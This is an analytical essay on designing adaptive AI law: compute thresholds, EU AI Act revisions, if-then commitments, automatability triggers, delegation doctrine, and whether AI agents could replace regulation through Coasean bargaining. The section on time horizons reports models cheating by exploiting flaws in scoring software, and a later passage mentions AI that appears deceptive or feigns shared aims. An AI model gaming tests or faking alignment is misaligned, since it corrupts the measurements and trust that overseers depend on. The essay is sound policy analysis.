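California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a new model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) explains that 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million when researchers proposed the first threshold in 2023. Computing gets cheaper every year, so smaller companies could eventually have afforded 10²⁶ operations, and the dollar threshold would have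 kept them exempt. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but apart from adjustments for inflation, only the legislature could have changed the dollar figure.

Winter and Bullock, writing for LawAI, argue that the dollar threshold would have been "more or less obsolete" by January 2025. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled the best American models. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model.

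The $6 million figure leaves out most of the cost of developing such a model. In its technical report on the base model, V3, DeepSeek multiplied the hours of chip use by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The total excludes earlier research, failed experiments, salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the further training that produced R1. But SB 1047 also counted only the computing power used for training, so R1 would have stayed far below the threshold even if DeepSeek's whole programme had cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

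"Obsolete" is still too strong, because the bill would have continued to cover the most expensive American models. V3 also fell far below the operations threshold. It uses 37 billion of its weights at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Lowering only this threshold, as the agency could have done from 2027, would not have brought R1 under the law, because a model had to meet both thresholds.

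Missing R1 could be a serious gap if legislators wanted the bill to cover every model with a dangerous ability, but it hardly matters if they wanted to regulate only the few richest developers.

These two purposes need thresholds that move in opposite directions. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. The threshold in a law aimed at that ability would therefore have to keep falling. The computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to Kolt and colleagues. If this continues, the threshold in a law aimed only at the leading models will have to keep rising. An agency that can change the threshold would still need the legislature to specify which purpose the law serves.

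### Should the law cover models or companies?

The amount of computing used to train a model has become a less reliable guide to its ability since developers built "reasoning" models, which perform better when they do more computing to answer a question. Reuel and Undheim also expect some developers to split a large model into several products, each just below the threshold. In 2025 Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying rules to companies instead of individual models, based on each company's total spending on AI research or computing.

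| What the law counts | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | A developer can estimate it before training starts | Efficient models, and small models that specialise in something dangerous |
| Cost of that computation | Small firms stay exempt as computing gets cheaper | Cheap models that are as capable as expensive ones |
| The company's spending | It covers everything a large developer does, including work on unreleased models | A small company with a dangerous model |
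| Ability in tests | It is closest to what legislators care about | Abilities that the tests fail to reveal |

A company-based definition would probably work best for duties such as securing computers or protecting whistleblowers, which concern the whole organisation. It works less well for a danger that spreads with the model. If a large developer publishes its model's weights, a small company can modify the model without ever spending enough to be covered by the law.

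Officials can update some parts of the EU's AI Act but not others. The Commission can amend several annexes, including the list of high-risk uses. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can extend the duties to models below the threshold or change the threshold without a new law. These provisions make the threshold less likely to fail in the way SB 1047's might have.

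But the Act attaches these duties to models, not companies, and the Commission can't change that. Winter and Bullock point out that it is often unclear when a modified model becomes a new one with its own duties. This matters to any company that updates its models every few weeks.

The Act was also nearly out of date before it passed. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, with risk categories based on what people use an AI system for. General-purpose models did not fit these categories because one model can have thousands of uses. Legislators had to add rules for them, and Reuel and Undheim note that this was possible only because the negotiations were still going on.

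### A law revised before it applied

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

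The Omnibus shows that even a large body of law can change before it does damage. But legislators learned little about whether the high-risk duties would work, since companies had not yet had to follow them. A major reason for the delay was that the technical standards needed for compliance were late. Companies that prepared on time spent money early that others saved by waiting. Those that waited may expect another delay in 2027 and wait again.

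The Commission had first proposed something closer to an if-then rule. The duties would have started some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the dates in the final law. Legislators kept only the dates, which are easier to plan around but may come before the standards are ready.

### When nobody can measure the trigger

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This looks like a good trigger for rules on AI systems that work independently, although in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To measure longer horizons, METR needs longer tasks, and it must first time skilled people completing many of them.

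Cheating makes the measurement harder still. A model may, for example, exploit a flaw in the scoring software instead of doing the task. In June 2026 METR's estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. A law triggered at 100 hours would apply to the model under one scoring method but not under another. If horizons double roughly every four months, as Anthropic estimates, the gap between 11 and 270 hours equals about a year and a half of progress.

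A rule can specify how to score a model that cheats on a test, but both options have drawbacks. Counting cheating as failure could hide real ability, since finding a flaw in a scoring system takes skill that could also be useful to an attacker. If cheating counts as success, the model is credited with the ability to do a week's work because it found a trick. Legislators could ask for both scores and apply the duty if either passes the threshold, provided they accept more false alarms.

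Rule writers also have to decide what happens when no test gives a clear answer. If the duty starts only after someone proves that a model is dangerous, weak tests benefit the developer. If it starts whenever tests can't rule the danger out, it may apply to nearly every advanced model, because, as the Carnegie Endowment paper concedes, evaluators will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely. For a danger like biological weapons, requiring better security early is easier to justify than imposing a ban early.

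### When nobody wants to obey

A company can easily make an if-then promise while the trigger looks distant, but keeping it may become much harder later. Anthropic's 2024 policy committed the company to pause deployment and development if the required safeguards were not in place. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

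Karnofsky had expected this problem and suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause" for when a developer that had made no such commitment was close to building a more capable model. Anthropic's reasoning is also understandable, since a pause by one careful company might only let a less careful one take the lead. But if every developer promised to pause only when it was well ahead, at most one would have to pause at any time, and none would in a close race.

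A law that covers all developers removes much of this excuse, though it can't bind developers in other countries. Governments can also retreat from their commitments, as the Omnibus shows. A legislature can make retreat harder by having a duty start automatically once a named test gives a certain result. Opponents then have to pass a new law to stop it, whereas if the duty needed a minister's order, they would only have to persuade the minister to wait.

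People can also explain a trigger away once AI reaches it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, imagines triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI that seems deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have since met or nearly met these triggers, and that developers should therefore pause. This is weak evidence of broken promises, because the author chose the triggers with hindsight and nobody had agreed to them. But it does show why the wording matters, since "deceptive behaviour" could mean a single lie in an artificial test or a long campaign against the developer, and few people would want the same response to both.

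### Waiting until compliance is cheap

Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI, propose an "automatability trigger", which depends on the cost of compliance instead of the level of danger. They expect AI agents to take over much of the compliance work, such as testing models, watching for security breaches and writing reports. Legislators could therefore pass a law now whose duties start only when AI can do most of that work.

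Their sample bill would fine anyone who exports, without permission, a model that took more than $10 million of computing power to train and that makes engineering a pathogen much easier for a novice than the internet alone would. Human experts do most of the testing for this ability today, and small companies may be unable to afford them. The bill would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify the models it covers. The test would have to cost at most $10,000 per model, which is 0.1% of the training cost of the cheapest model covered, and its false positive and false negative rates could each be at most 1%. These numbers are placeholders that legislators could change.

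The 1% limit would be very hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a test misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, evaluators would have to try it on about 300 models they knew to be dangerous and miss none. Far fewer than 300 such models exist, so the Secretary would have to rely on harmless substitutes or judgement.

Even classifying one model could take a large trial. The bill would cover a model that raises a novice's chance of success by 50%, which could mean either a relative increase or 50 percentage points. Suppose one novice in ten would succeed using only the internet. A relative increase of 50% would bring that to 15%, and a trial would need almost 700 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. An increase of 50 percentage points would bring it to 60%, and about a dozen people in each group would be enough.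 A legislature could easily fix this ambiguity.

More seriously, the trigger ignores how much harm the duty would prevent. Suppose testing a model costs $1 million today and prevents $5 million of expected harm. A government that waits until testing costs $10,000 gives up a net benefit of $4 million for every model in the meantime. If testing prevents only $100,000 of expected harm, waiting is sensible. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that the duty might start too late if dangerous abilities arrive before the automated test does. This seems quite likely for biological weapons, because a system that can judge expert advice on pathogens probably needs much of the expertise required to give it.

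The proposal's incentive to build automated tests is also circular. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that passing the law would encourage companies to build them, because they would expect a market. But nobody has to buy a test until the duty starts, and the duty can't start until a test exists. The developers with the most expertise might prefer that nobody builds one. Public money could help, for example through the subsidised computing power and advance promises to buy a working product that O'Keefe and Frazier suggest.

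Automation also won't make every duty easy to meet. A six-month wait before release takes six months however good the software is, and AI agents can't guard a data centre's doors. In a shorter article for Lawfare, O'Keefe and Frazier add that companies would still have to divert resources from more productive work. The law professor Paul Ohm is more optimistic. In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), he argues that AI will drive the cost of complying with one more rule toward zero.

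An article in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, argues that when AI makes legal work cheaper, both sides in a lawsuit may do more of it instead of saving money, because each needs better work than the other. Digital documents could have made it cheaper for the parties to review each other's files, but litigators took advantage of the growing number of documents. Routine incident reports are less likely to start such a contest, because writing a longer report than someone else brings no advantage, but a dispute over whether a profitable model may stay on sale would be much more like a lawsuit.

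Automatability triggers, which start a legal duty once automation makes compliance cheap, are most promising for duties that are useful but not urgent, such as detailed reports from smaller companies. For catastrophic risks, a legislature could start the duty when compliance becomes cheap or when a model fails a safety test, whichever comes first. It could also set a final date on which the duty starts if neither condition has triggered it.

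### How much can Congress leave to an agency?

Most of these designs let an agency make important decisions, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold or what counts as a frontier model. In the United States, the Constitution limits how far Congress can delegate such decisions.

Old precedents support if-then rules. In 1892 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the president to suspend duty-free imports of certain goods from countries whose tariffs he found unfair. The Court reasoned that Congress had made the law and the president was only finding the fact that triggered it. Since 1928 the Court has asked whether Congress gave the official an "intelligible principle" to follow. Few laws fail this test. The Court struck down two in 1935, and in 2025 it again declined to make the test stricter.

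The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle. It requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied it in 2022 to the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's limits on emissions from power stations. O'Keefe and Frazier cite the plan as an example of compliance costs that were far lower than officials had estimated, largely because renewable energy became cheaper. The Court still ruled against the plan because it found that the agency lacked the authority to impose it. An agency that tried to license frontier models under an old trade or communications law would probably lose for the same reason. It would have a much better chance under a new law that mentioned frontier models and told the agency to keep the definition up to date.

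Since 2024, federal judges have also had to decide for themselves what an unclear law means, rather than defer to an agency's reading. If Congress used the term "frontier model" without defining it or clearly asking an agency to do so, a judge would decide whether a modified model counts as a new one.

Congress can't reserve a veto over an agency's decisions, because the Supreme Court struck down such vetoes in 1983. To overturn a badly chosen threshold, Congress would have to pass a law, which the president could veto. It also can't give a private body the final say, so METR could run the tests, but a federal official would have to make the decision.

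Courts would be more likely to uphold a narrow delegation, which Winter and Bullock also favour, than a general power over "dangerous AI". Congress could, for example, define frontier models by training computation and let an agency move the threshold within a stated range when algorithms or chips improve. But if training computation stopped being a useful guide to what models can do, the agency could not switch to another measure without a new law.

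## Why do some expect AI to replace regulation with private bargaining?

Conditional rules, sunset clauses and flexible definitions all need a government to write and enforce them. Some economists and technologists think AI could make many such rules unnecessary. They expect AI agents (software that acts on somebody's behalf) to make negotiation so cheap that people can settle among themselves many of the conflicts that governments now settle. If they are right, a legislature that can't predict what AI will do would have fewer rules to get wrong. The argument starts from the Coase theorem, named after the British economist Ronald Coase.

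### A factory, five neighbours and a filter

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who have no say in the decision that causes it. Factory smoke is the standard example. In the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky's textbook *An Introduction to Law and Economics*, the smoke does $75 of damage to each of five residents, or $375 in all. A $150 filter on the chimney would prevent the damage. Each resident could instead buy protection for $50, or $250 in all, so the filter is the cheapest solution.

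Suppose the residents have a legal right to clean air. The factory's owner can pay $375 in compensation, pay $250 for protection or install the filter for $150, and will choose the filter. Now suppose the factory has a right to pollute. If the five residents can bargain for free, they will offer to pay for the filter, because it costs each of them $30, while protection costs each of them $50. The factory gets the filter in both cases, but the law determines who pays for it.

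According to the Coase theorem, which generalises this result, private bargaining reaches an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start, if those rights are clear and there are no transaction costs. Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other parties, bargaining with them, and monitoring and enforcing the agreement.

If the factory is allowed to pollute and joint bargaining costs each resident $60 in time and legal fees, a share in the filter costs $90 instead of $30. Each resident then buys their own protection instead, and together they spend $100 more than the filter would have cost. A government could avoid this waste by giving the residents a right to clean air or by ordering the factory to install the filter. Either policy would be worthwhile if it cost less than $100 to administer.

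If AI agents did the bargaining for $1 per resident, a share in the filter would cost $31, and the residents would buy it after all.

| Who holds the right | Bargaining cost per resident | Result | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The residents | Any | The factory installs the filter | $150 |
| The factory | $0 | The residents pay for the filter | $150 |
| The factory | $60 | Each resident buys protection | $250 |
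| The factory | $1 | The residents pay for the filter | $155 |

The bargaining cost in this example only has to fall below $20 per resident, not to zero. At $1 per resident, even a perfectly informed regulator could save the residents and the factory only $5 in total, and a real regulator might do worse than bargaining. If the residents had found a way to protect themselves for $20 each and the regulator didn't know, an order to install the filter would waste $50. Hayek's point about scattered knowledge, which Dickinson uses against detailed AI laws, is therefore also an argument for bargaining.

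### What Coase used the theorem for

Coase made the argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He was criticising economists who followed Arthur Pigou and wanted governments to tax or restrict whoever caused harm, much as Acemoglu and Lensman would tax risky uses of AI. Coase objected that preventing harm to one party harms the other. Stopping a factory's smoke helps its neighbours but hurts the factory and its customers, so he argued that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

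His main example was a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Suppose a third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he isn't liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to give it up, so keeping it means turning down $3. Under either rule, he keeps the steer only if it earns him at least $3 more than its other costs.

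Coase also discussed a real dispute. In 1873 a London doctor, Octavius Sturges, built a consulting room against the wall of a confectioner's kitchen. One of the kitchen's mortars for crushing sugar and almonds had stood there for at least 50 years. The thumping interfered with Sturges's stethoscope, so he sued and won. Coase thought the two men might have reached a satisfactory bargain instead. The legal historian A. W. Brian Simpson (1996) agrees, and suggests that they may have failed to do so because bargaining was costly, because one or both men behaved irrationally, or because they disagreed about who would win in court. A cheap AI negotiator would remove the first obstacle, but would help with the others only if the two men trusted its advice.

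In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), Coase called the theorem a "stepping stone" towards the study of economies with transaction costs. He showed that if transactions cost nothing, as the standard theory of the time assumed, Pigou's taxes were unnecessary because the parties would reach an efficient bargain without them. He was exposing a problem in other economists' reasoning. In real markets, he pointed out, people bear the costs of discovering prices, negotiating, drawing up contracts, carrying out inspections and settling disputes.

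Coase also denied that the theorem proves bargaining better than regulation when transactions are costly. He thought economists could find out which works better only by studying what real governments do. In 1960 he accepted that regulation might sometimes work better, for example when smoke affects many people. By 1988, as Simpson notes, he had become more sceptical of regulation and saw a case against intervention unless there was evidence for it, mainly because studies suggested that American regulation had commonly made matters worse.

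Ronald Coase complained that people often called a world without transaction costs a "Coasian world." In his 1988 book *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, quoted in *The Real Coase Theorems*, he wrote that it was really the world of modern economic theory, which he had hoped to persuade economists to leave.

In the same book, Coase observed that if transactions cost nothing, speeding them up costs nothing either, so people could experience an eternity in a split second. He meant that zero cost is different in kind from very low cost. A city of one million people, for example, has about 500 billion pairs of residents. If AI agents could settle one dispute between each pair for a cent, a single round would cost $5 billion. If settling disputes were free, the agents could repeat the round every second forever. Coase saw little point in spending much time on such a world, and wanted economists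 to put transaction costs back into their theories.

### Krier's proposal

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, has described in detail how AI agents might bring real life closer to the Coase theorem. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), which he wrote in a personal capacity, he argues that governments impose blunt rules mainly because millions of people can't easily find each other, state their terms and make a deal. He expects AI agents to do this for them.

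Under the proposal, everyone would first get a personal AI agent that learns their preferences over time. An agent might learn that its user tolerates loud music on Saturday but not on Sunday, or that she would share a car if it added less than ten minutes to her commute. Cryptographic methods could let agents bargain over such preferences without revealing the private data behind them.

The agents would then put prices on externalities. If a child on a street has asthma, the parents' agent could charge diesel trucks a high "clean air fee" to enter the street. A delivery company's agent would compare the fee with the cost of another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to get to hospital, everyone's agents could drop their prices to clear the road. Automated escrow, in which a neutral account holds the money until both sides keep their promises, would make many of these small deals enforceable.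 Instead of relying on a sugar tax, a health insurer could offer lower premiums to customers who let their agents discourage them from buying sugary food.

AI agents could also let thousands of people bargain as a group. In Krier's version of the factory example, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting more pollution. Organising so many people is often too expensive today, which is one reason a factory can more easily get away with polluting a poor neighbourhood.

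In a large group, one member can hold out for an absurd price. Suppose a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street. Krier suggests a voluntary bargaining club in which each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. Software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the developer accepts, all the owners receive the same price. Krier argues that owners then have reason to be honest, because one who exaggerates may prevent the deal and gains nothing if it goes through. This is true only if no owner's own figure determines the common price.

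Owners might still name a huge sum to block a building they dislike. Krier would discourage this by taxing owners on the values they declare, an idea associated with the economist Arnold Harberger. At a hypothetical rate of 1% a year, an owner who claims a home is worth $10 million would owe $100,000 a year, compared with $5,000 for an honest owner of a $500,000 home. The usual version also discourages owners from declaring too little by requiring them to sell to anyone who offers the declared price, but Krier leaves out this requirement.

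He adds that agents could represent people who lose when nobody builds, such as tenants who pay higher rents. A group that vetoed a building would have to compensate them. Homeowners who must pay for a veto no longer have a full right to block the building, so compensation redistributes the rights that people bargain over, while the clubs and taxes make bargaining easier.

Krier suggests settling some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes rather than money. But in his main example of such a dispute, over an ugly building, the developer buys the residents' consent.

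### What Krier leaves to the state

Agents can't bargain until somebody decides who holds which right. Krier would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics. In Benzell and Fradkin's podcast interview *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, he explained how a noise curfew could work. Before 11 pm, a neighbour who wanted quiet would have to pay the host of a party, and after 11 pm the host would have to pay the neighbour.

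He accepts that the starting point affects more than who pays. A poor farmer might sell a right to clean air cheaply because he needs cash, even if the pollution does a lot of damage. People also tend to demand more to give up a right than they would pay to get it. To reduce inequality in bargaining, governments could give people vouchers for a basic agent or for computing power.

The state would also enforce criminal law and run the courts that make a trucking company pay its clean air fee. Krier calls the state in this role a "framework guarantor" rather than a central planner. He acknowledges that no outside power can force a government to keep its bargains, but hopes that public records and automated audits would make cheating harder.

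Krier also leaves catastrophic risks to the state, and wants it to prohibit actions that create them. Someone who wants to release a pathogen is not looking for a deal, and no payment could make up for the result. He opposes a government monopoly over AI laboratories and expects competition to do much to make agents loyal to their users, but his proposal is compatible with a law that requires developers to test models for dangerous biological knowledge. The rules that bargaining might replace mostly cover matters such as noise, traffic, building and diet.

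Krier is also more careful about costs than some of his language suggests. He uses the word "obliterate" in a heading about transaction costs, but writes below it that agents could massively reduce them. He agrees with critics that some costs would move elsewhere, such as to computing and privacy protection. He thinks work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies. In the interview, he called very cheap negotiation "a big assumption" and said he had hardly thought about when it might happen. He could imagine agents arranging meetings within a couple of years, but expected bargaining over noise to take longer because city councils and residents would have to adopt it.

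### Cheaper transactions in ordinary markets

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents could dramatically lower transaction costs because much of the work behind a transaction is human labour that software can do cheaply. Andrey Fradkin, one of the podcast's hosts, is one of the paper's five authors and was working for Amazon at the time. The paper, last updated in August 2026, is a chapter of a forthcoming book on transformative AI.

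| Cost | How agents could lower it | What people could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | They compare thousands of options, where a person looks at a few | Consider nearly every suitable home or job |
| Bargaining | They negotiate with many sellers at once and don't get tired | Start in January 2026 on a rental for summer 2027 |
| Stating preferences | They infer detailed preferences from ordinary language and past choices | Use matching systems that need long rankings |
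| Asking sensitive questions | Both sides' agents ask every legal question and pass on only the relevant answers | Learn about maternity leave without seeming to plan one |

The third row matters most for market design. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure called deferred acceptance. In a simple job market, it works as follows:

1. Each applicant applies to his or her favourite employer.
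2. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest.
3. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and employers may drop someone they were keeping in favour of someone better.
4. The procedure ends when no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply, and the provisional matches become final.

The matching procedure leaves no applicant and employer who would both prefer each other to what they got, and applicants can't gain by lying about their preferences. But it works properly only if people can rank all the options they would accept. Few people could rank 1,000 jobs, so most matching websites recommend a few options, often the same popular ones to everybody. An AI agent might produce the ranking from a conversation. It could also point out preferences that its user had never put into words. For example, it might notice that a home buyer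 keeps choosing houses near parks.

Existing evidence covers only parts of such a market. Shahidi and colleagues cite one study in which job seekers had better outcomes after interviews with AI than with people, and another in which software that helped applicants with their writing increased hiring. Both studies suggest AI can do some of the work in a transaction, but they don't show that a whole market of agents would work well.

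If AI agents make it cheaper to find suppliers, write contracts and check the work, some companies may also start buying services that they now produce themselves. Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because using the market is expensive.

Shahidi and colleagues make a weaker argument against regulation than Krier does. Most of their paper is about shopping, housing and jobs, where the buyer and seller already deal with each other, rather than pollution that affects people outside the deal. Agents can also create externalities, for example by flooding employers with applications. They visit websites so often that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, now lets site owners charge them for access. Shahidi and colleagues compare this to a Pigouvian charge, the kind of remedy that Coase was criticising. They expect new regulatory problems with market power, liability and privacy,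 and say the overall effect on welfare is still an open question.

They also explicitly set aside superintelligence, which they define as AI that is "omniscient in every dimension relative to humans". The "singularity" in their title refers to a steep fall in transaction costs, and their argument does not require self-improving machines.

### Does a singularity imply free bargaining?

Even so, the two ideas often appear together. In 2017 a post on The Unbroken Window, an economics blog, replied to people who hoped that AI would eventually make central planning work. The post argued that computers powerful enough to work out what everyone wants and how to produce it would also eliminate all transaction costs. People could then solve any social problem by bargaining, without a planner, provided somebody held the initial rights.

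Someone who expects a technological singularity might also expect bargaining to cost nothing, because reading contracts, comparing offers and haggling are mostly mental work. If AI makes intelligence almost free, the costs of this work should become very small, and it is easy to go a step further and treat them as zero.

But a singularity could happen while bargaining stayed expensive. An AI system might improve itself rapidly inside one company's laboratory while the factory's neighbours still had no agents of their own. Even if they had agents, part of the $60 might pay for air sensors or for suing an owner who broke the agreement, and faster thinking would not remove those expenses. Rapid change could also create new harms before a legislature or court had decided who held the rights, which the Coase theorem assumes are clear.

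Bargaining could also become much cheaper without a singularity. In the factory example, the cost only has to fall from $60 to less than $20, and a reliable agent that schedules meetings and drafts contracts might be enough to achieve that. Coase noted that money reduces transaction costs because a seller no longer has to find a buyer who owns something the seller wants. In a research programme for ARIA, a British government funding agency, Obadia (2026) claims that AI is already "collapsing" the costs of coordination. Like Krier, he expects many agents with different aims rather than a single all-powerful AI.

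How far bargaining costs must fall depends on the conflict. If the filter cost $240 instead of $150, it would save only $10 compared with protection, so bargaining would have to cost less than $2 per resident. A legislator who wants to repeal a pollution rule therefore needs to know what bargaining would cost the people who breathe the smoke. Neither a forecast of a singularity nor a general trend towards cheaper transactions provides that figure.

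## Can policy safely assume that transaction costs will fall to zero?

In the factory example, the smoke did $75 of damage to each resident, and everybody knew it. In a real town, only the residents know how much the smoke bothers them, and anyone who hopes for compensation has a reason to exaggerate. An AI agent can deliver a resident's claim instantly, but that doesn't help the factory's owner judge whether the claim is true.

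Cheaper computation should greatly reduce the cost of finding the other parties to a deal, exchanging offers, drafting contracts and checking routine performance. But even if all of this were free, people would still hide the lowest offer they would accept, one person could still block a deal that everyone else wanted, and some promises would be worthless because nobody could enforce them.

Whether these obstacles count as transaction costs depends partly on the definition. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) treats private information as a transaction cost. By that definition, a forecast of zero transaction costs implies that nobody will be able to keep a secret from the people they bargain with, which is a far stronger claim than saying AI will make legal work cheap.

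### A buyer and a seller with secrets

Suppose one person owns an object and another may want to buy it. The seller knows the lowest price she would accept, and the buyer knows the highest price he would pay, but neither knows the other's figure. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee all of the following:

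- The sale happens whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.
- Both people take part willingly, because neither expects to lose by it.
- No outsider has to add money.

The proof assumes that the two values are independent, that each could fall anywhere within some range, and that the two ranges overlap. It covers every possible procedure, so a faster negotiator is still subject to its result.

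Getting buyers and sellers to reveal their true values costs money. Suppose a mediator charges the buyer whatever the seller states as her value, and pays the seller whatever the buyer states as his. Neither can get a better price by lying, so both tell the truth and every worthwhile sale happens. But if her value is 0.4 and his is 0.6, the mediator collects 0.4 and pays out 0.6, losing 0.2, which is the entire gain from the sale. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the mediator loses an average of 1/6 per pair, and no smaller subsidy would be enough.

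Without a subsidy, the best procedure for this example is simple. Each side names a price in secret, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade halfway between the two. Both sides bluff a little. In one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, they name these prices:

*seller's price = 2/3 × her value + 1/4*

*buyer's price = 2/3 × his value + 1/12*

They therefore trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. If her value is 0.4 and his is 0.6, she asks for about 0.52, he offers about 0.48, and they miss a deal worth 0.2. Buyers and sellers miss about 44% of worthwhile deals this way. The missed deals are the least valuable ones, so the procedure still captures about 84% of the possible gains (9/64 out of 1/6).

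A much cruder method, in which an outsider fixes the price at 1/2 and each side accepts or refuses, does nearly as well. Kang and Vondrák (2019) calculate in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* that the pair then captures a gain of 1/8, which is 75% of the possible gains. Neither side has a reason to bluff, and the outsider only has to know the average value. In this example, the most sophisticated voluntary bargaining improves on this simple rule by about nine percentage points.

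AI agents would not remove the incentive to bluff. The cryptography that Krier suggests can keep a user's lowest price secret, but it can't verify that the user stated it truthfully. A loyal agent would bluff on its user's behalf, and Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers' agents to withhold information to get better prices. Agents could help by narrowing the uncertainty about what each side would accept. If everyone knew that the seller's value was below 0.4 and the buyer's was above 0.6, both would always gain from trading at 0.5.

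Competition helps more, because a seller who asks too much loses the sale to somebody else. For the same example, Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989) calculated in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* that the best procedure loses 15.6% of the possible gains with one buyer and one seller, 5.6% with two of each, and only 0.7% with six of each. Private information is therefore a minor obstacle in large markets for flats or freelance work, where agents could bring more buyers and sellers together. But competition doesn't help people who live beside a factory, because they can't choose a different factory to bargain with.

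### When everyone has to agree

Private information is a bigger obstacle to a deal when many people must consent. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied yes-or-no decisions that require unanimous consent. They proved that, under mild conditions, if people's valuations of a change are private and independent, the chance that a group agrees to a worthwhile change falls towards zero as the group grows.

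Suppose a factory owner wants to expand. Only the residents know what the extra smoke would cost them, and each resident's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expansion is worth 0.6 per resident to the owner, who offers each of them 0.6.

| Residents | Chance that the expansion is worth more than it costs | Chance that everyone accepts | Chance that a majority accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
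| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 86% | 0.6% | 63% |
| 100 | More than 99.9% | Practically zero | 97% |

As the town grows, the expansion becomes almost certain to be worthwhile, but it almost certainly won't go ahead. The owner could guarantee everyone's consent by paying each resident 1, but that would total more than the expansion is worth. Paying residents according to how much they suffer would be cheaper, but then everyone would claim to suffer a lot. In a large group, one exaggerated claim is unlikely to decide whether the deal goes ahead, so residents risk little by exaggerating.

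Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, shows that legal rights determine whether people understate or overstate the harm that pollution does to them. If a factory has the right to pollute, residents have to pay it to stop, so they understate the harm and hope that others will pay. If each resident has a right to clean air, they overstate the harm to get more compensation.

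A right in between can balance the two incentives. If the law lets the factory run at half capacity, a resident doesn't know whether the town will end up paying for less smoke or collecting money for more, so lying in either direction is risky. Neeman proves that with a suitable limit and a good mediator, voluntary bargaining can sometimes reach the efficient result. In other cases an arbitrator has to impose a small loss on somebody. With private information, who holds the rights at the start matters a great deal for efficiency, contrary to what the Coase theorem implies. A legislature may have to choose a pollution limit before bargaining can work, though a range of limits will do.

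The oil industry shows how long such deals can take. Several owners often hold land above the same oil field, and they waste less if they run the field jointly. Research cited in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) found that in 1975, more than a century after the first American oil discovery, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not fully under joint management, although it was generally agreed to be efficient. Oil companies could afford good negotiators, so the cost of bargaining probably wasn't their main problem.

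Some deals fail even when everyone has the same information, because staying out pays better than joining. Suppose there are ten firms, and automating saves a firm 10 but costs each of the ten firms 3, because the workers it lays off buy less. If all of them automate, each ends up 20 worse off than if none had, so they would all gain from a pact against automating. But a firm gains 7 by staying out if the others keep to the pact. The others could threaten to scrap it unless everyone joins, but the threat is not believable, because any four firms do better by keeping a pact among themselves than by scrapping it. The pact therefore tends to shrink to four firms while the other six automate.

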